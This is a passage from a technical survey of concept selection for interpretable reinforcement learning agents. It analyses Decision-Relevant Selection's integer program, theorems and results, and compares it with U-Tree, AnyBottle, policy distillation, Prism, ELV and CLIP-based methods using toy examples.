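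If the weights instead reflect how often the agent visits each state, the problem disappears. An agent in an odd state is nearly always in state 1, so the odd group appears to carry almost no penalty and the agent moves there. Van Roy proves that weighting states by how often the resulting policy visits them removes one factor of 1/(1 − γ) from the bound on the average loss. But the weights and the policy depend on each other, so consistent weights may not exist, and he knew of no algorithm guaranteed to find them. Methods that learn values from the states the agent visits still approximate such weights. Raman and colleagues' concept policies learn this way, so the squared factor is probably too pessimistic for them.

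How often an agent visits a state depends on its policy. Under the optimal policy, the ring agent spends 5% of its time in even states, with later steps discounted as rewards are, because it leaves an even state at once and never returns. The share rises to 9.3% when the agent's only concept is "divisible by 3", and to 50% when its only concept is the one that is true everywhere. A designer who weights errors by the optimal policy's visits would underestimate how much the even states matter to an agent with worse concepts.

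Petrik and Subramanian prove that a frequency-weighted error can replace the worst-case error for their method, which plans for the least favourable weights within each group. The proof requires that no action make any state much more likely than it is under a fixed reference distribution, and that merged states occur in similar proportions whatever the policy. The flooded path meets the second condition because the commuter can't change how often it floods. Her battery doesn't, because it is low every other morning if she follows the optimal policy and almost every morning if she always rides.

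## Selecting a subset from a fixed bank

Raman and colleagues' algorithm, Decision-Relevant Selection (DRS), takes a concept bank and a budget k and returns at most k concepts for the agent to use. It runs before anyone trains a concept policy, so the designer can compare sets of concepts without a full training run for each. She needs an ordinary agent that already performs well, estimates of that agent's action values, and a solver for integer programs (optimisation problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers).

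### From a trained agent to a list of distances

DRS starts from a policy that acts on the raw input and uses no concepts. Raman and colleagues train this policy with proximal policy optimization and treat it as the optimal policy π*, though in practice it is only close to optimal. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also uses an opaque model to guide the selection of concepts for classifiers.

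The policy gives one action per state, but a Q-distance needs values for all actions, including those the agent would never take. Raman and colleagues therefore train a separate network, Q_θ, to estimate them. Each time the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and lands in state s′, training adjusts the network to shrink

( Q_θ(s,a) − [ r + γ Q_θ⁻(s′,a′) ] )²,

where a′ is the action with the highest Q_θ in s′. The square brackets hold the reward just received plus the discounted value of what comes next, and the network's estimate should match that total. Q_θ⁻ is an older copy of the network. The training program refreshes it only now and then, so the target doesn't move with every adjustment.

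Scoring concept sets by how well they predict the agent's observations would avoid the extra network, but it can select the wrong set even with more data. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) describes a grouping that merges two states with different best actions but can predict better than the correct grouping, whatever policy the agent follows. The agent chooses its actions using the faulty grouping, so the data it generates can't reveal the mistake.

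Next, the trained policy plays for 200,000 steps, and the states it visits form the pairs for the Q-distances. (Raman and colleagues use 10,000 steps to compare optimal actions.) The 200,000 states could form 20 billion pairs, but many states share a description even under the full bank, so no subset of that bank can separate them. In Pong, the 200,000 steps contained only 1,951 distinct descriptions, which form about 1.9 million pairs.

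The trader who sells umbrellas or ice cream has only four kinds of day, and so six pairs. Her takings on those days give the following list:

| Pair of days | Q-distance | Different best product? | Does "it is raining" separate them? | Does "it is market day" separate them? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rainy market, dry ordinary | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
| dry market, rainy ordinary | 7 | yes | yes | yes |
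| rainy market, rainy ordinary | 6 | no | no | yes |
| dry market, dry ordinary | 6 | no | no | yes |
| rainy market, dry market | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| rainy ordinary, dry ordinary | 1 | yes | yes | no |

The solver needs nothing else. It doesn't see the raw states, and it doesn't train any policy.

### The integer program

The program has two kinds of unknown, each either 0 or 1. For every concept j in the bank, xⱼ is 1 if the agent gets to use that concept. For every pair of states, Y(s,s′) is 1 if the pair counts as separated. The program looks for the values that

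minimise Σ D(s,s′) × (1 − Y(s,s′)),

where the sum runs over all pairs and D is the Q-distance. A separated pair adds nothing to the sum, and any other pair adds its Q-distance. If the trader can have only one concept, "it is raining" leaves 6 + 6 = 12 and "it is market day" leaves 1 + 1 = 2.

Four constraints limit the solution.

The budget constraint allows at most k concepts:

Σ xⱼ ≤ k.

The separation constraint stops a pair from counting as separated unless the agent has a concept that tells the two states apart:

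Y(s,s′) ≤ Σ xⱼ, summed over the concepts j with cⱼ(s) ≠ cⱼ(s′).

If no selected concept differs between the two states, the right-hand side is 0 and so is Y. One differing concept is enough for Y to reach its maximum. Adding a duplicate of a selected concept therefore doesn't improve the program's objective, but a method that scores concepts one at a time can easily select both.

The ordering constraint makes the pairs count from the top of the list down:

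Y(s,s′) ≥ Y(t,t′) whenever D(s,s′) > D(t,t′).

A pair counts only if every pair with a larger Q-distance also counts. For "it is raining", the two pairs at distance 7 count. The pairs at distance 6 don't, because the concept fails to separate them. The pairs at distance 1 therefore don't count either, even though the concept separates them.

The action constraint brings in action separation. Of all the pairs with different optimal actions, at least a share ρ must count as separated:

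Σ Y(s,s′) ≥ ρ × (number of pairs with π*(s) ≠ π*(s′)), summed over those pairs.

The trader has four such pairs. If we ignore the ordering constraint, "it is raining" separates all four and "it is market day" separates two. Setting ρ = 0.75 rules out "it is market day", so the program selects "it is raining" despite its larger sum of 12. This is the right choice because what she should sell depends only on the weather.

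Problems of this kind are older than concept-based agents. The test cover problem is to find the fewest yes-or-no tests that tell every pair of items apart. *AutoGrable* (2026) uses it to study how to turn tables into graphs. Fenn and Moscato (2017), in *Target Curricula via Selection of Minimum Feature Sets*, use a version that ignores pairs with the same label. The task is to find k features such that no two examples with different labels agree on all k. If the label is the optimal action, this is exactly action separation with a budget. DRS adds a weight for each pair and allows some pairs to stay merged when the budget is too small to separate them all.

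### Why the choice is hard

Raman and colleagues prove that finding the k concepts with the highest average reward is NP-hard. A fast algorithm that worked in every case would also give fast algorithms for a large family of problems for which nobody has found one. Their proof shows that a method that always finds the best concepts could also solve maximum coverage, a problem already known to be NP-hard.

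Suppose a city can fit pothole detectors to the buses on k of its routes. Each street has a weight, such as its traffic, and the city wants the chosen routes to cover as much weight as possible. Routes overlap, so the k best individual routes may not make the best combination.

To turn this into concept selection, we give every street i two states, L and R. The agent starts in one of these states at random and chooses left or right once, which ends the game. In the L state, left earns the street's weight wᵢ and right earns nothing. In the R state, the rewards are swapped. Each bus route becomes one concept, which is true in the R states of the streets on that route and false in all other states.

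With any selection of concepts, the agent's best rule is to go right if at least one concept is true and left otherwise. It is then correct in every L state. In an R state, it is correct only if one of the selected routes covers the street, since otherwise all its concepts are false and the state looks like an L state. With n streets, the average reward is

(1/2n) × (total weight of all streets + total weight of covered streets).

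The total weight of all streets is fixed, so the concepts with the highest average reward are the routes that cover the most weight. The construction already uses perfect detectors and known action values, so better detectors or value estimates would not make the problem easy.

Without the ordering and action constraints, the DRS program is a maximum coverage problem. The items to cover are pairs of states, weighted by their Q-distances, and each concept covers the pairs it separates. A simple shortcut for such problems is to select the concept that separates the most total Q-distance, then the one that separates the most of what remains, and so on. *Selective Prediction from Agreement* (2026) applies the same shortcut to choosing which examples to label, and cites the classical guarantee that it covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total.

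The stairwell light with two switches shows how much the missing share can matter. If the bank also contains an irrelevant concept, "the date is even", there are eight states, four with the light on and four with it off, so 16 pairs need separating. Each switch separates 8 of them. The date also separates 8, because half of the pairs combine an even date with an odd one.

Three concepts tie in the shortcut's first round. If it picks the date, it can add only one switch in the second round, and the resulting set separates 12 of the 16 pairs, or 75%. With that set, the agent can only guess whether the light is on. An exact solver compares whole combinations and selects the two switches, which together separate all 16 pairs.

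Raman and colleagues' greedy baseline is cruder than this shortcut because it scores each concept on its own, regardless of which pairs the other selected concepts already separate. They didn't include the shortcut, which counts pairs as DRS does, among their baselines, so their experiments can't show how much of DRS's advantage comes from solving the program exactly and how much from counting pairs.

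### The version with a proof and the version in the experiments

DRS provably finds a set with the smallest possible abstraction error among all sets of at most k concepts. The theorem requires the ordering constraint and ρ = 0, which turns off the action constraint.

The proof relies mainly on the ordering constraint. Let τ be the largest Q-distance among the pairs that a concept set fails to separate. No pair below τ counts as separated, so the sum includes a merged pair at τ and every pair further down the list. A set whose first failure comes lower down has a smaller sum, because it includes only some of those pairs. Minimizing the sum therefore moves the first failure as far down the list as the budget allows, and the Q-distance at that point is the abstraction error.

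In the experiments, Raman and colleagues drop the ordering constraint and set ρ to 0.75. The objective then sums the Q-distances of all merged pairs, and the set with the smallest sum may not have the smallest maximum.

Suppose the agent has room for one more concept. Concept A would separate one pair at distance 10, and concept B would separate twenty pairs at distance 1. No other pairs remain merged.

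| Concept added | Sum without ordering | Sum with ordering | Abstraction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| B | 10 | 30 | 10 |

With the ordering constraint, the program doesn't count B's twenty pairs because B still merges the pair at distance 10, so it selects A. Without the constraint, it selects B, and the abstraction error is ten times larger than necessary. This ratio has no upper limit. For example, 101 pairs at distance 1 outweigh one pair at distance 100, and Pong has 1.9 million pairs, so a single pair has very little effect on the selection.

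B could still be the better choice for the agent. If all the pairs come up equally often and each mistake loses as much value as the Q-distance suggests, twenty small mistakes lose more value than one large one. But if the pair at distance 10 is a patient who needs insulin and a patient whom insulin would endanger, a designer would probably want A. The program, as Raman and colleagues run it, will not alert her to such a case.

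The action constraint gives limited protection because it counts pairs without regard to how far apart they are. It allows a quarter of the pairs with different optimal actions to stay merged, including the worst ones. If the solver finds no solution at ρ = 0.75, Raman and colleagues lower ρ in steps of 0.05 until it does, so the share of pairs that must be separated may be below 0.75.

Separating 75% of the pairs that matter can also leave the agent guessing, as one switch and the date do in the stairwell. When concept values vary independently, an irrelevant concept that is true half the time separates half of any pairs that are still merged. Two such concepts separate 75%, and eleven separate all but one pair in 2,048. A small sum can thus come from concepts that don't help the agent at all. These concepts don't lower the abstraction error, because some pair at the largest distance would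 remain merged.

This is an argument for the ordering constraint, but the trader's case shows why Raman and colleagues found it too pessimistic. Under the constraint, "it is raining" gets credit only for the two pairs at distance 7, which are half of the four pairs with different best products, so it no longer satisfies ρ = 0.75. "It is market day" also gets credit for only half. The program has no solution until ρ is lowered to 0.5. It then selects "it is market day", which leaves a sum of 2, and the trader has to guess the weather. The outcome is the same with ρ = 0, the value the theorem requires.

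For the trader, only the version without the proof selects the right concept. The theorem is still correct, because it concerns only the abstraction error.

The experiments support this. Raman and colleagues tested the ordering constraint and four values of ρ (0, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.99) in MiniGrid and in CartPole, a pole-balancing game. With accurate detectors, restoring the ordering constraint lowered the reward in CartPole, and so did setting ρ to 0 or 0.99. Both games are also among the five used to compare DRS with other methods, so its lead in these two may be partly due to this choice of settings.

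### Errors in the action values

A second theorem allows for mistakes in the estimated action values. Suppose every estimate is within δ of the true value. A Q-distance compares two values, so it can be wrong by up to 2δ. With δ = 1, the best concept set might have a true abstraction error of 2 that looks like 4, while another set has a true error of 6 that also looks like 4. The program can't distinguish them and may return the worse one. In general,

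ε(selected set) ≤ ε(best set) + 4δ.

One 2δ comes from overestimating the error of the best set and the other from underestimating the error of the selected one.

The extra 4δ adds 8δ/(1 − γ)² to the loss permitted by Abel and colleagues' performance bound. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and δ = 0.01, that is 800, but total discounted reward can't exceed 100 if each reward lies between 0 and 1. A designer also can't easily check δ, because measuring it requires the true action values.

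The theorem builds on the optimality result, so it applies to the version with the ordering constraint. When the program minimises the sum, small errors can add up over many pairs. If the 1.9 million pairs in Pong all had a spurious Q-distance of 0.01, together they would count as much in the sum as 19,000 pairs with a true Q-distance of 1. Both theorems cover only the states in the sample, and a state that the trained policy never visited can't influence the selection.

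### Results with accurate detectors

Raman and colleagues tested DRS in five environments. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. MiniGrid is the key-and-door game. Pong and Boxing are Atari video games. Glucose simulates a patient with type 1 diabetes. The agent chooses an insulin dose every five simulated minutes, and its reward falls when blood sugar is too high or too low.

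To isolate the effect of selection, they first gave the agents the true concept values. Each agent could use a quarter of the K concepts in the bank (k = K/4). They compared DRS with random selection, the variance ranking and the greedy baseline, and repeated every experiment with six random seeds.

| Environment | Concepts kept | DRS compared with the best baseline |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 3 of 12 | 159% higher reward |
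| MiniGrid | 11 of 44 | 28% higher |
| Pong | 57 of 228 | poor result |
| Boxing | a quarter | 5% higher |
| Glucose | 10 of about 40 | 44% higher |

The percentages refer to rewards on a scale from 0 to 100, so the best baseline can't have scored more than 39 in CartPole or 78 in MiniGrid, well short of the maximum in both games. In Boxing, the lead is small enough that a designer might not notice it.

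For Glucose, the percentage lead depends heavily on where the scale starts. Raman and colleagues set its zero at a raw reward of −20 and its top at 40, based on how all their policies performed. Suppose one method earned −5 and another 1.6. On this scale they would score 25 and 36, a lead of 44%. If the scale started at −15, the same rewards would give a lead of 66%. Raman and colleagues also report two different figures for what seems to be the same comparison, 44% in the main experiment and 131% for 10 concepts in a test that varies k. Both figures favor the same method, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

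CartPole has a different problem, noisy training. Raman and colleagues report that small differences in the concepts or the course of training sometimes change the reward greatly. A lead of 159% is too large to dismiss as noise, but six seeds give only a rough estimate of its size. There are only 220 ways to select 3 concepts from 12, so it would be feasible to train a policy on each subset and see how close DRS comes to the best.

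DRS's lead also depends on the concept budget. In MiniGrid, DRS was 96% better than the alternatives with 7 concepts but only 28% better with 11, possibly because the other methods also pick up the important concepts when they can select more. In CartPole, the lead grew from 32% with 2 concepts to 159% with 3. With only 2 concepts, no agent scored above 38 on the 100-point scale, so even a good selection could help only a little.

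Raman and colleagues don't explain why DRS did poorly in Pong with accurate concept values, although it did well there with imperfect detectors. One possible reason is that Q-distance also counts differences that no action can change. Once the ball has passed the agent's paddle, the point is lost whatever the agent does, so all action values drop together, and states before and after that moment are far apart in Q-distance. While the ball is still on its way, a paddle slightly too high and one slightly too low need opposite moves, but their values may be nearly equal because the agent has time to correct a mistake. A program that minimises the sum could therefore fill many of its 57 slots with concepts that show who is about to score. The action constraint limits this but doesn't prevent it.

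Another possibility is that many different selections of 57 concepts separate almost all of the sampled pairs. The sum would then be close to zero for all of them, and the program would have little basis for choosing between them, even though some would be much easier to learn from than others. Checking how many pairs each method left merged, and whether those pairs needed different actions, would help to distinguish these explanations.

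### What DRS selected in the key-and-door game

In MiniGrid, Raman and colleagues report how many concepts of each kind DRS kept on average:

| Property | Concepts in the bank | Concepts selected |
|---|---|---|
| agent's column | 5 | 1 |
| agent's row | 5 | 2 |
| agent's direction | 4 | 3 |
| whether the cell to the right is free | 2 | 0 |
| whether the cell to the left is free | 2 | 1 |
| whether the cell below is free | 2 | 0 |
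| whether the cell above is free | 2 | 1 |
| key's column | 5 | 0 |
| key's row | 5 | 1 |
| door's column | 5 | 0 |
| door's row | 5 | 1 |
| whether the door is open | 2 | 1 |

The selection contains no exact duplicates. It never includes both halves of a yes-or-no property, and it leaves out the fourth direction. The separation constraint should produce this result, since adding a redundant concept does not help satisfy it.

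The subset leaves out most of the agent's exact position. With one column concept, the agent can tell only whether it is in that column or in one of the other four. Knowing whether the cells to the left and above are free may make up for some of this, because walls are predictable. The single concept for the key's row could also show whether the agent is carrying the key, if a key that has been picked up gets its own row number.

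DRS beat the other methods without keeping the door's column or the key's column, which a person choosing by hand would probably have included because they sound essential to a game about a key and a door. But a supervisor would find the agent harder to follow than the concept names suggest, because she would have to work out how the policy uses "the key is in row 0" when it has no other information about the key.

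### Running time

All the selection methods finished in under ten minutes in every environment. DRS took longer than the variance ranking and the greedy baseline, and spent much of its time solving the program and running the trained policy to find its preferred actions. These times exclude estimating the action values, which takes up to another ten minutes, and training the ordinary policy at the start and the concept policy at the end, each of which can take hours. DRS requires a trained agent and its action values, which choosing by hand does not, but it avoids training concept policies repeatedly.

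Ten minutes can be enough for an NP-hard problem, even though Pong alone has more than 10⁵⁴ possible selections. NP-hardness describes the worst case, and a solver can often rule out huge numbers of combinations at once. Fenn and Moscato also found that a commercial solver could solve each of their feature problems exactly in much less time than it took to train the Boolean networks the features were for.

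Raman and colleagues tested DRS on a larger bank by adding redundant concepts to Pong until the number of concepts doubled. The running time rose by only 23%. This is a fairly easy test, because redundant concepts separate no new pairs and a solver can discard exact copies before it starts. DRS could take much longer on a bank of more than 400 concepts that all separate different pairs.

### The bird photographs and the hand-made banks

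Raman and colleagues also used bird photographs to test whether DRS could replace a human who selects concepts. They adapted DRS to classification by setting the distance between two photographs to 1 if they show different species and 0 if they show the same one. DRS and the variance ranking both selected the 112 concepts in the manual set. With only 80 concepts, DRS's accuracy stayed within 0.6% of the manual set's.

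The variance ranking matched the "manual" set because of how that set was made. The labels for the original 312 concepts came from individual crowdworkers and were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs were labeled "black wings", for example, all crow photographs got that label. They then kept the 112 concepts that were present in at least 10 of the 200 species, without judging which ones a birdwatcher would need.

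This filter is almost the same as ranking concepts by variance. Variance is highest for concepts that are true half the time, so any concept found in 5% to 95% of species ranks above any concept found in fewer than 5%. Unless some concepts are present in nearly every species, the 112 with the highest variance are the 112 that pass the filter. Agreement with the "manual" selection therefore shows that a method favours common concepts, but is little evidence that it can match an expert's judgement.

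It is less clear why DRS agreed too. Eight yes-or-no concepts can produce 256 different descriptions, in principle enough for 200 species, so 112 slots are probably far more than the program needs to separate every pair. Many other selections should have done just as well. A test with far fewer slots would better show whether DRS and the variance ranking select different bird features.

People also wrote the concept banks for the five reinforcement learning environments. The full state in CartPole consists of the cart's position and velocity and the pole's angle and angular velocity. Raman and colleagues used fixed thresholds to turn these four numbers into 12 concepts, two each for position and angle and four each for the velocities. The 228 concepts in Pong come from the positions and speeds of the ball and paddles and the distances between them. For Glucose, they set the thresholds by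 hand and spaced them more closely near zero for some features. For MiniGrid, they started from the same kind of list that Ye and colleagues had used, which was enough for near-perfect play.

DRS therefore started from lists of variables already known to be important, and its task was mostly to select which cut-off points to keep. This is still useful, as the results in CartPole and MiniGrid suggest. But these banks contain few candidates as irrelevant as "the date is even". An irrelevant concept that varies freely can separate many pairs by chance, so adding a few dozen of them to the Pong bank would be a harder test than adding redundant copies.

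## Growing, generating and learning concepts

The selection methods that Raman and colleagues compared all choose from a bank of concepts that people wrote in advance, so they cannot add a distinction that the bank lacks. Other methods add distinctions as the agent gains experience, take concepts from a language model, or extract them from a trained network. Whether a method gives different descriptions to states with different best actions depends largely on what it optimises.

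### Splitting a state when its rewards differ

The idea of adding distinctions only when the task calls for them is older than concept models. McCallum (1993), in *Overcoming Incomplete Perception with Utile Distinction Memory*, studied agents that can't perceive everything relevant at once and have to remember some of it. His agent keeps a set of internal states and splits one only if the split creates a "utile distinction", meaning one that helps the agent predict future reward.

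*Learning Visual Routines with Reinforcement Learning* (1996) describes his later algorithm, U-Tree, which applies the test to individual features of what the agent perceives. U-Tree builds a decision tree from a list of features and a log of all the agent's perceptions, actions and rewards. Each branching point checks one feature or action, either now or a fixed number of steps ago. Each leaf acts as a single state with its own action values.

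The tree starts as one leaf. Below every leaf, the algorithm keeps provisional branches, called the fringe, and sorts the logged experiences into them. If the rewards that followed differ enough between two branches, the branches become real leaves.

Suppose the commuter with the electric bicycle starts with one leaf, so she treats all mornings alike. She has logged ten rides and the total discounted reward that followed each one, which varies a little with the wind. The fringe contains two possible splits:

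| Split | First group | Second group | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| battery full or low | 15, 15, 16, 16, 17 | 10, 10, 11, 11, 12 | 1 |
| date even or odd | 10, 11, 12, 15, 16 | 10, 11, 15, 16, 17 | 0.2 |

The last column is the statistic of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which U-Tree uses. For every number x, the test compares the share of each group that is at or below x, and the statistic is the largest difference between the two shares. All the rides on a low battery are at or below 12 and none of the rides on a full one are, so the largest difference is 1. Only two of the 252 ways to divide ten rides into two groups of five give a difference of 1, so the p-value is 2/252, or about 0.008. For the date, the largest difference is as small as these ten numbers allow.

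The algorithm therefore splits on the battery and ignores the date. Each new leaf gets its own action values and fringe, and the search continues below both leaves.

Since the test compares rewards, U-Tree's criterion is something like value separation. It would split on "today is payday", even though that never changes whether the commuter should ride. It would also split a state that always yields 5 points from one that yields 0 or 10 with equal chance, because the test compares whole distributions, not just averages. Such splits add leaves but don't cause wrong actions.

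Missing splits are more serious. If the cycle path floods one morning in a hundred, after 100 rides the lowest p-value the test can give is 2/100. A commuter who requires a p-value of 0.01 would have to ride through a second flood before her tree had a branch for flooding.

A one-level fringe also misses the two switches of the stairwell light, because neither switch alone predicts the reward. McCallum lets the designer deepen the fringe so that the algorithm tests combinations of features. The computation grows quickly, since 44 yes-or-no concepts form 946 pairs to consider below each leaf.

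McCallum tested U-Tree on a simulated highway, where the agent steers between faster and slower trucks but can't control its speed. It looks in one direction at a time and perceives seven features, such as the distance and colour of whatever it is looking at. It loses 10 points for scraping a slower truck and 1 point for each step with a truck honking behind it, and otherwise gains 0.1 points per step. The features have over 2,500 combinations, and some decisions depend on three steps of memory. A table of all three-step histories would need more than 15 billion rows, whereas U-Tree needed 143 leaves. Its learned policy also drove better than one an expert spent two hours writing.

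### Adding what a teacher's outputs leave unexplained

U-Tree has to learn from reward alone which distinctions matter. If a good but opaque model already exists, its outputs contain much of this information. AnyBottle, by Stammer and colleagues, uses such a model as a teacher to choose concepts for classifying images and text.

The method needs a pretrained network that turns each input into vectors, a teacher that predicts labels from those vectors, and a pool of unnamed candidate concepts, but no concept labels. The pool comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each vector as a long list of activations, most of them zero. Each activation tends to respond to one recognisable pattern, such as a toothed chain.

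In each round, AnyBottle first predicts the teacher's outputs as well as it can from a weighted sum of the concepts chosen so far. The part it can't predict is the residual, R. It takes the inputs with the largest residuals and finds the parts of them, such as patches of an image, that influence the teacher but not the current concept model. Concepts that are active in enough of these blind spots become candidates. Each candidate j gets the score

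sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖,

where cⱼ lists the concept's activation on every input. The score is high if the concept's activation rises and falls with the residual. AnyBottle adds the candidate with the highest score, retrains the concept model and starts the next round. It stops when the model is nearly as accurate as the teacher, when several rounds bring no improvement, when no useful candidates remain, or at a fixed limit.

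The result depends on what the teacher outputs. If it outputs the trader's expected takings from umbrellas and from ice cream on each of her four kinds of day, "it is market day" scores 6 in the first round and "it is raining" scores 1, because a market day changes both takings by 6 points and rain changes them by 1. If the teacher outputs 1 for the better product and 0 for the other, "it is raining" scores 1 and "it is market day" scores 0. A designer who can use only one concept would want the second kind of teacher.

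If the residual reached zero, any two inputs with the same concept description would have the same teacher output. This would be value separation if the teacher outputs optimal action values, or action separation if it outputs the optimal action. But AnyBottle usually stops earlier, and its stopping rules use averages over all inputs, so the concepts can still miss a rare distinction.

The weighted sum also limits AnyBottle. In the stairwell, each switch scores zero, and both together explain none of the teacher's choices, because no weighted sum of the two switches can represent "exactly one of them is up". AnyBottle would stop with the agent still guessing, unless the pool happened to contain that combination as a single pattern.

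Stammer and colleagues compared AnyBottle with a linear classifier that uses the whole pool of concepts. AnyBottle needed 16 to 60 times fewer concepts on five of six image datasets. In sorting news articles by topic, both reached 90.4% accuracy, AnyBottle with about 94 concepts and the linear classifier with 31,477.

On average across the image datasets, AnyBottle used 145 concepts and came within 0.4 percentage points of the teacher. When random choice replaced all the selection steps, the model needed 231 concepts and fell 2.1 points short. Selection helps, but random choice also does well, so the pool must contain many concepts that can replace one another. A test with 10 or 20 concepts would show more about the quality of the selection.

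The teacher also limits what AnyBottle can find. On one set of medical abstracts, a teacher with no training for the task was right about 28% of the time. The concept model reached 44%, but the linear classifier trained on true labels reached 71%. Stammer and colleagues warn that if the teacher relies on a shortcut, the concepts will reproduce it. AnyBottle also can't add a concept that is missing from the pool, although a needed concept is less likely to be missing from a pool of thousands than from a bank of 44.

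### Copying a trained policy

A policy that already performs well is the natural teacher for an agent. In policy distillation, a second policy, the student, learns to reproduce the teacher's choices. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning via Concept-Based Policy Distillation* (Bekkemoen and Langseth, 2025) uses a concept-based form of distillation to make deep reinforcement learning interpretable.

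If the student sees only concepts, its training loss can show whether they are sufficient. Suppose the teacher takes action a in a share pₐ of the states with a given description. The student can do no better than predict these shares, and with the standard loss for this kind of training, the average loss for that description is then

−Σ pₐ ln pₐ.

This is zero if the teacher always takes the same action there, and positive otherwise. When the teacher has one fixed action per state, the student's loss can therefore approach zero only if the concepts have action separation on the states in the training data.

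For the trader, a student given the concept "it is raining" can reach a loss of zero. If half of all days are rainy, a student given only "it is market day" can't get below ln 2, or about 0.69, no matter how long it trains. Distillation doesn't add the missing concept, but a designer can find the situations that need one by checking which descriptions have a high loss.

Distillation also avoids the problem in Jong and Stone's four-state game, where an agent that sees only X learns the wrong first action from reward. The student copies the teacher's choice of the solid action at the start, so it earns the full 3 points without having to estimate the value of reaching X = 1.

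However, the loss penalizes every wrong action equally, whether it loses the trader 1 point or gives a patient a dangerous dose of insulin. The student's mistakes may also lead it into states the teacher never visited, for which it has no examples.

### Clusters from the agent's own features

In *Prism*, Pravetz (2026) uses distillation with concepts that come from the trained agent. The main test is Go on a 7 × 7 board. The agent's network turns each board into 128 numbers, called features, and K-means, a standard clustering algorithm, sorts the boards into 64 groups with similar features. The student policy receives only the board's group number, so in effect it has 64 concepts, exactly one of which is true at any time.

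K-means doesn't use actions or rewards, so it can put boards that need different moves in the same group. The method relies on the trained network to give such boards different features.

To test the concepts, Pravetz overrode the group number of 500 boards with five alternatives each, which changed the chosen move in 69.4% of cases. A second test ablated one concept at a time by playing random legal moves whenever that concept was true. Ablating C16, which was true in 15.4% of states, cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%, while ablating C47, the most common concept at 33.0%, cut it only to 90.6%.

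The ablation shows that a concept's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. But neither test measures decision-relevance as Raman and colleagues define it. An override can change a move without changing the outcome, and random moves can lose a game even if the same move is good in C16 and all its neighbours. One could test whether the agent needs C16 as a separate concept by merging it with another group, letting the student learn one action for both, and checking whether the win rate falls.

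The win rate is weak evidence that the groups separate the right boards, because the opponent usually loses even to a student whose concepts don't distinguish any boards. With concepts from Pravetz's best-trained agent, the student won 99.1% of its games, about as many as the original agent. But another agent put every board into a single group, and its student still won 98%. The single group gave that student no information about the position, so it presumably chose among legal moves in a fixed order of preference.

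The method failed on a harder test, Breakout, an Atari game in which the player moves a paddle to hit a ball. The original agent scored 15.1 points per life, while the student scored 0.3, the same as random play. The student's loss stayed at about 1.11, close to the ln 3 ≈ 1.10 expected from guessing among three equally common actions. Pravetz explains that K-means grouped frames that looked similar but needed opposite moves because the ball was travelling in different directions.

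The original agent's policy used the same features and played well, so they must have contained enough information to choose good moves. The clustering lost that information, probably because the ball's direction has only a small effect on the 512 numbers that describe a frame in this game. K-means groups frames mainly by whatever changes the features most, just as the variance ranking favoured concepts that vary a lot.

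### Learning concepts together with action values

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, avoid a separate clustering step by learning the concepts and the action values at the same time. Their method, ELV, is for teams of agents that each see only part of the situation. A network turns each agent's observations and past actions into a fixed number of concept slots, and the agent computes its action values from the slots. Training minimises a weighted sum of four errors:

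total loss = value error + λ₁ × global error + λ₂ × local error + λ₃ × prediction error.

The value error measures how far the action values are from the rewards that follow. The global error measures how well the slots reconstruct the state of the whole game, and the local error measures how well they reconstruct the agent's own observation. The prediction error measures how well the current slots and action predict the next slots. Early in training, agents also earn extra reward for reaching situations where this prediction fails, which encourages them to explore.

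The value error pushes apart states with different action values, because states with identical slots must get identical values. The other three terms aren't tied to decisions in this way and can use up space in the slots on details that help with reconstruction or prediction.

These terms can still help with learning. In battles from the strategy game StarCraft, removing the local reconstruction error hurt performance most on a map where six units face eight, but had little effect on a map that mainly tests navigation. On another hard map, the full method won more than 90% of its battles, while the version without the exploration reward got stuck in poor strategies. Performance on that map also dropped sharply with 8 slots. On small maps, 24 slots worked little better than fewer.

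The slots have no names when training ends. Sun and colleagues interpret each one by measuring which part of the reconstructed observation changes most when the slot changes. In one run, Concept 9 corresponded to a particular enemy unit. But each slot holds a whole vector of numbers and can encode much more than whether that unit is present, so a person who reads the label "enemy 3" may see only part of the information the agent uses.

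### Concepts that rebuild the image

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, choose concepts mainly by reconstruction. They start with CLIP, a pretrained model that represents images and text as vectors in the same space. A sparse autoencoder extracts candidate concepts from the image vectors. A language model that can read images then describes the pictures in which each candidate is most active, suggests names, and scores the named concepts on how visible they are and how useful they are for the task. The method discards concepts with low scores.

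The selection step then looks for the set C whose text vectors best rebuild the image vectors:

minimise over C: Σᵢ min over βᵢ of ‖Iᵢ − R(C)ᵀβᵢ‖².

Here Iᵢ is the vector of image i, R(C) contains the text vectors of the chosen concepts, and βᵢ contains the weight of each concept in the reconstruction. At each step, the algorithm adds the concept that most reduces the total error, skipping concepts that are exact combinations of those already chosen. The output is a list of named concepts, and a linear classifier predicts the label from the reconstructed images.

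The selection step uses no labels, so on its own it would still choose "the wall is in the sun" over "the battery is full" for the commuter. Only the language model's scores could prevent this, and Gong and colleagues instruct the model to give low scores to concepts that describe the background.

The concept model nonetheless classifies images well. Averaged over 11 datasets, it reached 86.97% accuracy, compared with 87.38% for a linear classifier that uses CLIP's image vectors directly. The gap is small partly by construction, since the more closely the concepts reconstruct the image vectors, the more closely a linear classifier that uses the concepts can match one that uses the vectors. The result shows that CLIP's vectors contain the information needed for these tasks, and that a large enough set of named concepts can preserve it.

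### Concepts from a language model

A designer can also use a language model to generate the whole concept bank. Gong and colleagues object that such banks often include properties that aren't visible in a picture, such as how a food tastes. The list is also generated without using the data or information about what the image network can detect. In their comparison, LaBo, which uses concepts written by a language model, averaged 85.72%, a practical difference of only about 1.3 percentage points.

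A better prompt may narrow the gap. Stammer and colleagues mention a method for text by Ludan and colleagues (2023), which prompts a language model for new concepts using examples that the current concepts misclassify. This comes closer to looking for decision-relevant concepts, since the examples show where a distinction is missing.

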